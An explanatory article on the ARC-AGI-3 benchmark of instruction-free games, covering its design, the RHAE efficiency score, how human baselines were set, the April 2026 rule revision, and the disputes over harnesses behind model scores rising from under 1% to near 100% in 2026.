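# ARC-AGI-3 and the charge that ARC Prize keeps moving the goalposts

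## From grid puzzles to games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark for AI systems made up of small turn-based video games that come without instructions. The player, human or machine, has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation released a preview in July 2025 and the full benchmark in March 2026. It is the third version in a series that began in 2019, and critics say that ARC Prize makes the test harder whenever AI models get close to passing it. The founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, reply that every version measures the same thing, how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

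Chollet is an AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and worked for years at Google. Knoop co-founded Zapier, a company that sells office automation. In a 2019 paper Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it already knows, plus a little experience, into skill at new tasks. He published a set of puzzles with the paper, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Since 2024 he and Knoop have run ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds new versions of ARC-AGI, holds a yearly prize contest and tests commercial models on tasks it keeps hidden. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in 2025 in the documents that accompany their models.

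### The puzzles, and why ARC Prize left them

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, with each grid at most 30 cells by 30. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver must find the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result cell by cell, and gets two attempts. In one simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the inside of every loop is yellow. Given a new grid of green lines, the solver must fill the closed shapes with yellow and leave the open ones alone. Anyone who understands "inside" and "outside" can do this without language or facts about the world.

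ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but combines more rules in each task. A harder version of the loop puzzle might add a legend in one corner that assigns a colour to each size of loop, and the solver would first have to recognise it as a legend. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the games, people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

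Both versions show the solver all the examples at the start, and the goal is always to produce the missing grid. The solver never has to explore to find information or work out what the goal is. ARC Prize wanted to test those two abilities, and no static puzzle can test them, however hard it is.

The other worry was that models could practise for the test. The test puzzles are secret, so a model cannot memorise the answers, but a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles are no longer very new to the model, even though it has never seen them. Chollet and colleagues believe that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 now suffer from this kind of overfitting.

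Their evidence is an excerpt from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. Models receive the puzzles as tables of digits, and the colour each digit stands for is purely ARC's convention. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match that convention.

Nobody would guess that pairing from the digits alone, so this is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Hundreds of ARC puzzles have been public for years for practice, and a model trained on large parts of the web could learn the colour code from them even if no developer had made any new ones. Knowing the code also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or deliberate, or measure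 how much it helped. To measure that, one would want to compare scores on puzzles in the usual code with scores on the same puzzles in an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from the preview period, puts the start of development in early 2025, around the time ARC-AGI-2 came out. Google didn't release Gemini 3 until late that year, so the colour code cannot be why ARC Prize turned to games. The suspicion behind it, though, plausibly shaped how ARC Prize later split the games into public and hidden sets.

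### Inside an environment

ARC Prize calls each game an environment. The player sees a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. The player sends one action and gets the next frame, or a short run of frames if something is moving. Nothing happens between actions, so quick reflexes don't help, and a model can think for any length of time without using up a turn.

ARC Prize's developer documentation lists seven actions and a reset, which restarts the level. Four of the actions usually mean up, down, left and right, and a fifth has an effect that differs from game to game. The other two are a click on any cell and undo. The interface shows which actions work in the current game, but not which of the 4,096 cells will respond to a click.

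Each environment has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy and serves as a wordless tutorial. Later levels keep the old mechanics, add new ones and require the player to combine them.

The public game ls20 shows how this works (games have code names so that the titles give nothing away). *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists the objects in the game's opening frame and logs an AI agent's first move. An orange and blue square stands on a tiled floor. A small white and grey plus sign lies elsewhere on the floor, and a black box with a blue figure inside is straight above the square. The edge of the screen shows the same figure, twice as large and rotated a quarter turn, along with a yellow bar and three red squares. Nothing indicates which of these the player controls.

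The agent spent six turns only studying the frame, then pressed "up". The orange and blue square moved one tile up and the yellow bar lost two cells, which showed that the square is the player and the bar is a supply of moves. The plus sign, six steps from the start, is the natural thing to try next. Stepping on it changes the large figure at the edge of the screen, far from the player, and anyone who misses the change may conclude that nothing happened. Once the large figure matches the one in the box, the player can walk into the box, and the level ends.

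Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe what later levels add. Level 2 adds pick-ups that refill the bar. In level 3 the figure must match in colour as well as shape. By level 8 of the preview version the player sees only part of the map.

ARC Prize names four abilities that such a game tests, and that first level involves all of them. Pressing "up" to see what moves is exploration. Working out that the plus sign alters the figure is modelling, the one ability carried over from the older puzzles. Deciding that the aim is to make the two figures match is goal-setting, and getting to the plus sign and then to the box before the bar runs out is planning and execution. ARC Prize's preview page also listed memory and "alignment", but neither has its own heading in the 2026 report.

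The only knowledge a game may require is what developmental psychologists call core knowledge priors, notions that children acquire very early: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and symmetries, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. Games can't use letters, digits, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". Each game must also be unlike existing video games and the others in the collection. To check whether two of the games differ enough, the developers ask whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games are probably too similar.

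To guard against lucky guesses, ARC Prize has a program press random buttons for a million steps, and the program must not beat any level after the tutorial. Random play may solve a level no more than 1 time in 10,000, though the limit is higher for tutorials. ARC Prize calculated that random play has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of ls20.

ARC Prize also wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception, and it may have achieved this better for people than for machines. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, wrote partial solutions to two preview games by hand and found that 80% of the code went into identifying objects. Banwait gave one model the first level of ls20 as a table of numbers, and it used up its 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture of the same frame, it needed 12 to 24. That was a single trial, so it is weak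 evidence. ARC Prize counters that models have solved some of the games through the ordinary interface when researchers gave them suitable hand-built software. However, one such package let the model process past frames with Python code, which also helps with perception.

The environments come in three sets. Twenty-five are public, and ARC Prize made these easier on purpose, to showcase the format. Fifty-five are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. Another 55 are fully private and are used for the contest. In ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The hidden games are harder and rely mostly on mechanics absent from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help little. This secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*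 page notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set and gives only overall scores for the other two.

### The 2025 preview contest

Before building most of these games, ARC Prize tested the format in a public contest that ran from July 18 to August 19, 2025. The contest used six games, three open for practice (including ls20) and three hidden. Entrants had to complete as many levels as they could, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* page, entries were ranked by their performance on the hidden games, with ties going to the entry that used fewer actions. ARC Prize received twelve entries and ran eight of them on the hidden games. The table gives five of the results from *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a recap ARC Prize published when the contest closed. The score is an early form of the efficiency measure, which compares an agent's action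 count with that of human players.

| Entry | Approach | Levels completed | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a neural network | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Search on a map of visited frames | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search on a map of visited frames | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with hand-written rules | 11 | 2.24% | 39,881 |
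| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |

StochasticGoose, the winner, uses a small neural network to predict from the current frame whether pressing each key or clicking each cell will change anything on the screen. It favours the actions that probably will. The network learns during play from the agent's own record of which actions changed something. In one run of vc33, a public game about shifting volumes between containers, the agent made nearly 350 useless clicks before it had learned what was clickable. ARC Prize designed the levels so that players would carry their knowledge forward, but StochasticGoose deletes its record and resets the network at every new level, according to *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the documentation published by its makers, Tufa Labs.

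Blind Squirrel, in second place, builds a map in which each distinct frame is a point and each action is a link from one point to another. It removes actions that change nothing or lead in circles. When it completes a level, it works backwards along the map, labels each frame by its distance from the end of the level, and trains a network on those labels to rank its next moves.

Rudakov and colleagues, who had entered Explore It Till You Solve It, later showed how much a program can solve by mapping a game without learning. Their program divides the frame into single-coloured patches, ignores anything that looks like a status bar, sorts the patches by how much they resemble buttons, and always heads for the nearest action it has not tried. The contest version had a bug that trapped it in a loop of resets. With the bug fixed, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, including 16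 on the hidden games, where Blind Squirrel had solved 13. On ls20 it took about 124 actions to solve level 1 and about 3,200 to solve level 2, but it never solved level 3, which had too many possible situations to search. In the same paper, a random player with 4,000 actions per game completed six hidden levels, compared with five for Fluxonian, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

ARC Prize concluded that some of its preview games were "too friendly to random search". The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes both winners as informed search, which tries as much as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance. That description is a little unfair, because both programs learned which moves were worth making. But neither learned what a game was about, and StochasticGoose took about 85,000 actions per game, while ARC Prize's charts of human play on the public games stop at 600.

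The ranking rule had helped them. Ranked by score, Fluxonian would have come second, since it finished few levels but wasted far fewer actions on them. For the launch, ARC Prize made action efficiency the official measure. This probably hinders this kind of search more than the screening for random play does, since a program that learns where to click can get past the screening. So ARC Prize did tighten the test after people had done well on it, but the change targeted brute force, at a time when the language-model entries were finishing fewer levels than the search programs. Tufa Labs also changed its approach. Its next entry, which won the first milestone prize of the 2026 contest, runs on an open language model that writes code, though ARC Prize calls it a spiritual successor to StochasticGoose.

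## What the score measures, and what it leaves out

ARC Prize scores agents by their actions because of how Chollet defined intelligence when he published the first puzzles. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill when they should have been measuring how a system acquires it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

His main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, its engineers had built the skill in, and neither the program nor what they had learned from it carried over beyond similar board games.

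Enough practice can also produce skill. OpenAI trained Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years of play. Five beat top human players, but it could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore divides a system's skill by what the system needed to get it. In simplified form:

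intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The scope is the set of tasks in the average, and a system is intelligent only relative to some scope. For human-like intelligence, Chollet picks tasks that matter to people. Priors are whatever the system already has at the start that helps with a task. In ls20, the game in which the player turns a figure until it matches another, they include the concepts of an object and a rotation. Experience is the new and relevant information that the system receives while it practises. A learner that needs a hundred steps to acquire a skill uses more experience than one that needs only ten to acquire the same skill.

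Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that a system can't get from practice. Suppose a system practices on two points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is "true above zero", but it fails if the test point is at −0.1 and is also true. When the simplest rule from practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence, however well the system performs.

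Chollet defines all three quantities through the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Nobody can compute such lengths in general, so test designers can use the formula as a guide but can't calculate its value. He also presents the formula as one useful definition of intelligence among many valid ones. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly says that efficient learning is surely a manifestation of intelligence, but probably not all of it.

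Chollet proposes a simpler way to compare a machine with a person, which is to choose tasks both can learn, fix a skill level both can reach, make sure they start with similar priors, and see which needs less experience. The ARC-AGI-3 score follows this method closely, except for the part about priors.

### From actions to a percentage

The score is called RHAE (pronounced "ray"), for Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level an agent finishes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline action count by the agent's action count and squares the result. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. The score for an environment is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number so that the early levels, which agents can sometimes solve by luck, count less. The total score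 is the unweighted average across environments.

Here is how this works for an agent that gets stuck on level 4 of a game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 40 | unfinished | 0% | 4/15 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0% | 5/15 | 0 |

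The agent scores 15%. Without the squaring it would score 23.3%.

An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a weaker score on another level in the game but not for an unfinished one. ARC Prize limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, which in the example is 6/15, or 40%.

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* has a mistake here. It applies the limit of 1.15 to the ratio of actions and then squares it, which would allow 132% on a level, while the text of the same report gives 115% as the maximum. The text is right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score itself to 1.15, and so does the formula in *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an agent whose results come from the official scoring program. Banwait likewise found that 62% of the levels completed in one run earned the maximum of 115%. An agent gets there with about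 7% fewer actions than the baseline. (The printed formula also assumes five levels, though every game has at least six. The weights extend in the obvious way.)

ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished at that pace earns only 4%. That is true of the level itself, but the levels unlock in order, so an agent stopped on one level can't score on any later ones. Agents that start slowly and then do well may be rare, but one that needed six times the human count for level 1 and then matched humans on the other four would score about 94% without the limit and zero with it. Some tutorial levels are also very short. People finish the first level of vc33 in fewer than five actions, so the limit there may be around 25.

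A score of 4 or 5% can come from an agent that works out the whole game but takes many more actions than a human, or from one that finishes only the tutorial level. An agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, and one that uses five times as many scores 4%. An agent that finishes the first of six levels in as many actions as a human, and never finishes another, scores 4.8%. A commenter in a Hacker News thread on *ARC-AGI-3* called the score useless for this reason on launch day.

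The complaint is much weaker for scores below 1%. Because of the cutoff, every finished level scores at least 4%. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, so it could have finished at most an eighth of the levels by weight, which is less than the combined weight of the first two levels in a six-level game. Slow play can't explain a score that low; the model failed to solve the games. The score does not show whether the model misread the frames, misunderstood the rules or forgot what it had already tried.

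Critics in the same thread also objected to the squaring. Chollet replied that the score is meant to discount brute force and reward the harder levels, and that it follows success weighted by path length, a standard measure from robot navigation. But that measure uses the plain ratio, so it is a precedent for comparing path lengths but not for squaring the result. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a better reason. Under a plain ratio, an agent that took twice as many actions as a human would still get half the credit, which ARC Prize considers too generous.

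The squaring can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose one agent finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as humans, and another matches humans on levels 1 to 3 and then gets stuck. They would score 50% and 40% with plain ratios, but they score 25% and 40% with squared ones. The agent that solved the hardest levels therefore gets the lower score, which fits badly with the aim of rewarding those levels.

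### Who sets the human baseline

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to play 414 candidate environments at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. They got no instructions and a single attempt at each game. At least ten people tried each environment, and ARC Prize accepted only the environments that at least two people solved completely. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took and takes the upper median, which is third place whether four or five people finished.

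ARC Prize concludes that humans can solve 100% of the environments. This result was guaranteed because ARC Prize revised or dropped the games that failed its human testing, and it doesn't mean that an average person scores 100%. In April 2026, ARC Prize released recordings of 342 attempts at the 25 public games with *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players solved r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35 and 2 of 12 solved sp80. Across the public games, 145 attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution, and the hidden games are harder.

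The same data put a ceiling on the average human score in some games. Ten people played ka59. Three finished all seven levels, two got most of the way, two finished only the first level and three finished none. Even with perfect efficiency, their average score could not have exceeded about 44%, because each player's score is limited by the weighted share of levels they complete. Across all the public games, momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, estimated from ARC Prize's charts that the average person would score between 40 and 80%. Average performance was also below 100% on the original puzzles, which Chollet described as fully solvable by humans. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of 1,729 people, put it at about 76% on the training puzzles.

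The summary of *ARC-AGI-3* compares a human score of 100% with the models' "below 1%". The 100% is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the "below 1%" is an efficiency score for a single player. One commenter on Hacker News suggested it would be fairer to pick a random human player for each game and score that person's moves as if an AI had made them. Even if the human score were only 40% by that method, the models' 0.5% at launch would still have been far behind.

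The user scaling01, whose objections opened the Hacker News thread, doubted that people who sign up for puzzle sessions are "regular people". Chollet answered that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, and that other benchmarks often use experts with doctorates as their baseline. This is a fair reply about who came to the testing centre, but it doesn't address who sets the baseline, because only the people who finish a level count towards it. Only 2 of 14 people finished the last level of bp35. On hard levels, the "median human" is therefore the median of the few people who finished, and the figure is probably noisy.

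### The change of April 2026

The first version of the rules, in March 2026, was stricter. It set the baseline at the second-best of the ten players on each level and capped each level's score at 100%. The revision of 20 April moved the baseline to the upper median and raised the cap to 115%.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for relaxing the baseline. In at least one level, players had to make a blind choice at the start that could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a strict baseline penalized them for bad luck. Also, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. On launch day, Chollet had defended the second-best player's result as a "very achievable" standard, so ARC Prize partly conceded to its critics within weeks.

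The published model scores changed too. The March figures here are those that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at launch.

| Model | March 2026 | Revision of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.10% |

Both rule changes can only raise a score, so the drop for GPT-5.4 must have another cause. ARC Prize's changelog lists new versions of 15 public games alongside the new rules. ARC Prize may also have revised hidden games or repeated some runs.

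ARC Prize estimated that the changes added about half a point for both humans and AI. That looks too small for humans, unless the median finisher usually needs only slightly more actions than the second-best. If the median finisher needs 1.5 times as many, the same play earns 2.25 times as many points below the limit. This adds almost nothing to a score of 0.3% but a lot to a score of 30%, so by making the scoring more lenient, ARC Prize mainly helped the stronger models that came later.

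### What the action count leaves out

The revised rule still limits the score. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) ran two models on the public games with software that helps a model build a simulation of each game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished all the games in 7,766 actions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 6,641. Both scored 100% because they reached the limit on more than 90% of the levels. Opus 5 equalled or beat the best recorded human first attempt in every game, but an agent that only matches the baseline throughout would also get an RHAE of 100%. For this reason, *VISTA* reports total actions next to the score, and *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games that uses RHAE, also reports RHAE without the limit.

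RHAE also leaves out how much an agent thinks between actions. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the action count as a single measure that covers data, time, computing power and risk. It works reasonably well for data and risk, since every action brings information and may do damage. A Hacker News commenter gave the example of a surgeon who removes a tumour in one operation and a machine that needs ten. The count works less well for time and computing power, because an agent can think for any length of time before it acts. In the runs by Lehmann and colleagues, Opus 5 made fewer moves than GPT-5.6 Sol but wrote more per move, about 3,500 tokens (fragments of words) compared with about 1,900, although the two companies count tokens differently. ARC Prize reports cost separately. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, lists a score of 62.7% in ARC Prize's common test setup and a cost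 of $26,000.

The score leaves out how much computing a system uses, which is at least consistent with Chollet's 2019 definition. His formula covers only how well a system uses information. He considered efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but left them as possible later additions.

Actions are an imperfect stand-in for information, though. The formula counts only new and relevant information as experience, so repeating a known move adds nothing. RHAE counts every action, including the walk to the exit after the player has understood the level. ARC Prize does this deliberately to test planning and execution along with exploration. It also has estimates of how few actions someone who already knows a game would need. Subtracting those from both the human's and the agent's counts would isolate the actions used for learning, which is closer to the definition.

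The more serious omission is priors, meaning what a system already knows before the test. A language model has trained on a large part of what people have written, including descriptions of thousands of games, before it plays its first one, and the score doesn't account for this. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet's 2019 paper, held that a test built on core knowledge was unsuitable for systems with more extensive priors, which would seem to exclude every model on the leaderboard.

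ARC Prize's best defence is that the formula counts prior knowledge only if it helps with the task. If the hidden games are truly new and need only core knowledge, what a model has read should help very little, and there is little to subtract. The defence therefore depends on how new the games are, and the public set provides some evidence. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and compared them with the published logs of AI agents. People drew on outside knowledge in 26% of their successful runs; one, for example, took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games. The agents did so in 22% of theirs, and likened one game to peg solitaire and another to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle about switching off lamps. The agents also recognised 7 to 11% of the games' mechanisms before seeing them in action,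 compared with 4% for people.

The agents may have done better at this partly because the public games had been online for months, and because people don't say everything they think. But both groups evidently brought more to the games than core knowledge. A new model may score higher than an old one because it is better at learning or because its training covered more games like these, and RHAE cannot distinguish between the two.

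## How models went from under 1% to about 100% in 2026

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, no AI model scored above 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games, the hidden set it uses to test commercial models. In September, one scored 99.9%. The models had improved a great deal by then, but ARC Prize had also added a second testing method that gives much higher scores.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
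|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A harness is the software around a model that passes it the game state, keeps its memory and sends its moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter uses features from the model's maker to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list which harness was used, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match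 their Provider Adapter scores.

### Why the early models failed

In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of two models that had scored below 0.5%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model worked out what an action did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotates a bucket, and by its sixth that another dips the bucket in paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the bucket and then dip it to copy the target picture in the corner.

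Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and used its actions to test that idea.

A model could beat a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports the character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the next one required pushing and matching shapes. The model kept its theory and never recovered.

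The two models tended to fail differently. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often found the right idea and then let go of it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept drifting back to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. (GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate mode that prompts a model to describe its thinking.)

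ARC Prize attributed all this to a weakness of the models. But the official setup made it hard for a model to retain an idea, and OpenAI later showed how much that mattered.

### The rule against harnesses

At launch, ARC Prize gave the models no tools. It told each one, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explained that it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software for this particular test. It compared the model to a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time with no briefing or tools. It argued that a truly general system won't need task-specific help. Results with custom software went on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize does not verify by default.

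ARC Prize also had some experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't.

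The example doesn't really support that conclusion. tr87 was not one of the three games, so the harness carried over to a game its builders had never seen. People also found bp35 one of the hardest public games. The two games show that a model could score zero under the official rules on a game it could play nearly as well as people, but they are too few to settle how well harnesses generalize.

### OpenAI's two settings

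GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the model's memory.

Models like Sol write private reasoning before they reply, but the official harness deleted it after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit, while people need about 50 actions for level 6 of vc33 alone.

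OpenAI ran the games again with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction replaces an overlong history with a summary, whereas the official harness cut off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure. It didn't report a separate score for each setting, so it's unclear which one helped more.

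Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% come from different sets of games, so comparing them can't show which model is better. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes this comparison. Opus 5's score comes from the hidden games, which are harder and on which Sol scored 7.8%.

Chollet replied, according to the same article, that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" are still not allowed, nor are those that contain knowledge of its format. He said companies may use general settings that they did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that they offer to all their customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if different companies use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

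That is a smaller retreat than it may seem. The launch rules already allowed for models using their own tools behind companies' developer interfaces, where ARC Prize can't see them. ARC Prize predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up there, as step-by-step reasoning had. Retained reasoning and compaction are ideas of that kind. The common setup also may not have treated models equally before the change. According to The Decoder, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

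### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Over the same summer, several teams reported scores close to 100% on the public games using much more elaborate software. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way, and two Claude models together reached 98.98%. But the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, while the people tested at ARC Prize's centre got only one attempt.

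In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for its AVO agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5 and finished all 183 levels. NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up code for graphics chips and changed only its tools and evaluation to play the games, which is decent evidence that the agent is general. But NVIDIA also advertised a rise from a "30% model baseline", which appears to be Opus 5's score on the hidden games. If so, the rise reflects both the agent and the easier games AVO played.

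ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by only replaying moves that people had recorded. Nobody suggests that AVO works like that, but anyone building an agent can watch it fail on the public games and adjust it until it succeeds. The public games are also easier. Under the official rules, Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the non-public games. When ARC Prize announced the first milestone winners of its own contest, it noted that one of them had found that checks on public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score.

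*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) goes much further in criticizing the public set, claiming that trivial strategies can "reach" every game in it, ten of them with a single blind action. Liew counts a game as reached when the game software reports a win. A single action can't finish a whole game, since every game has at least six levels.

In 18 of the games, a bug can produce that report. A click without coordinates crashes the game engine, and the software records the crash as a win. Liew found this on a local copy and did not confirm that it works on the contest server. Liew also lists eight games that can supposedly be won by repeating one action 50 to 200 times. For ls20, the listed solution is to press one direction key 129 times. Pressing one key can't turn the figure to match and then take the player to the box on level after level, so it more likely used up the player's lives.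 Liew's random player, with 200 actions per game, solved none of the 25 games.

Liew therefore found a bug worth fixing, but did not show that the games are trivial. The conclusion that only the hidden games are a real test still holds, mainly because of the replay program and the chance to practise on the public games. But the public scores were a good early sign of progress on the hidden games, where a model scored nearly 100% within two weeks of NVIDIA's post.

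### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize published all twelve scores, with the cost of each run (rounded in the table to the nearest hundred dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
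|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness at every effort level, and on games that Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

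Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasized the bottom row, where Astra with the adapter and no reasoning scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Constantin also pointed out that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different setups.

The second point is right, but the headline goes too far. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. When OpenAI gave Sol retained reasoning and compaction, the two features the adapter adds, Sol still reached only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. Most of the gap between Astra and Sol therefore comes from the models themselves.

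In the Standard column, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort, which suggests how the harness limits a model. A plausible reason is that a model with private reasoning switched off writes its reasoning in its reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it reasons privately, and the harness discards that reasoning. With more effort, the model presumably reasons well enough on each turn to make up for the loss.

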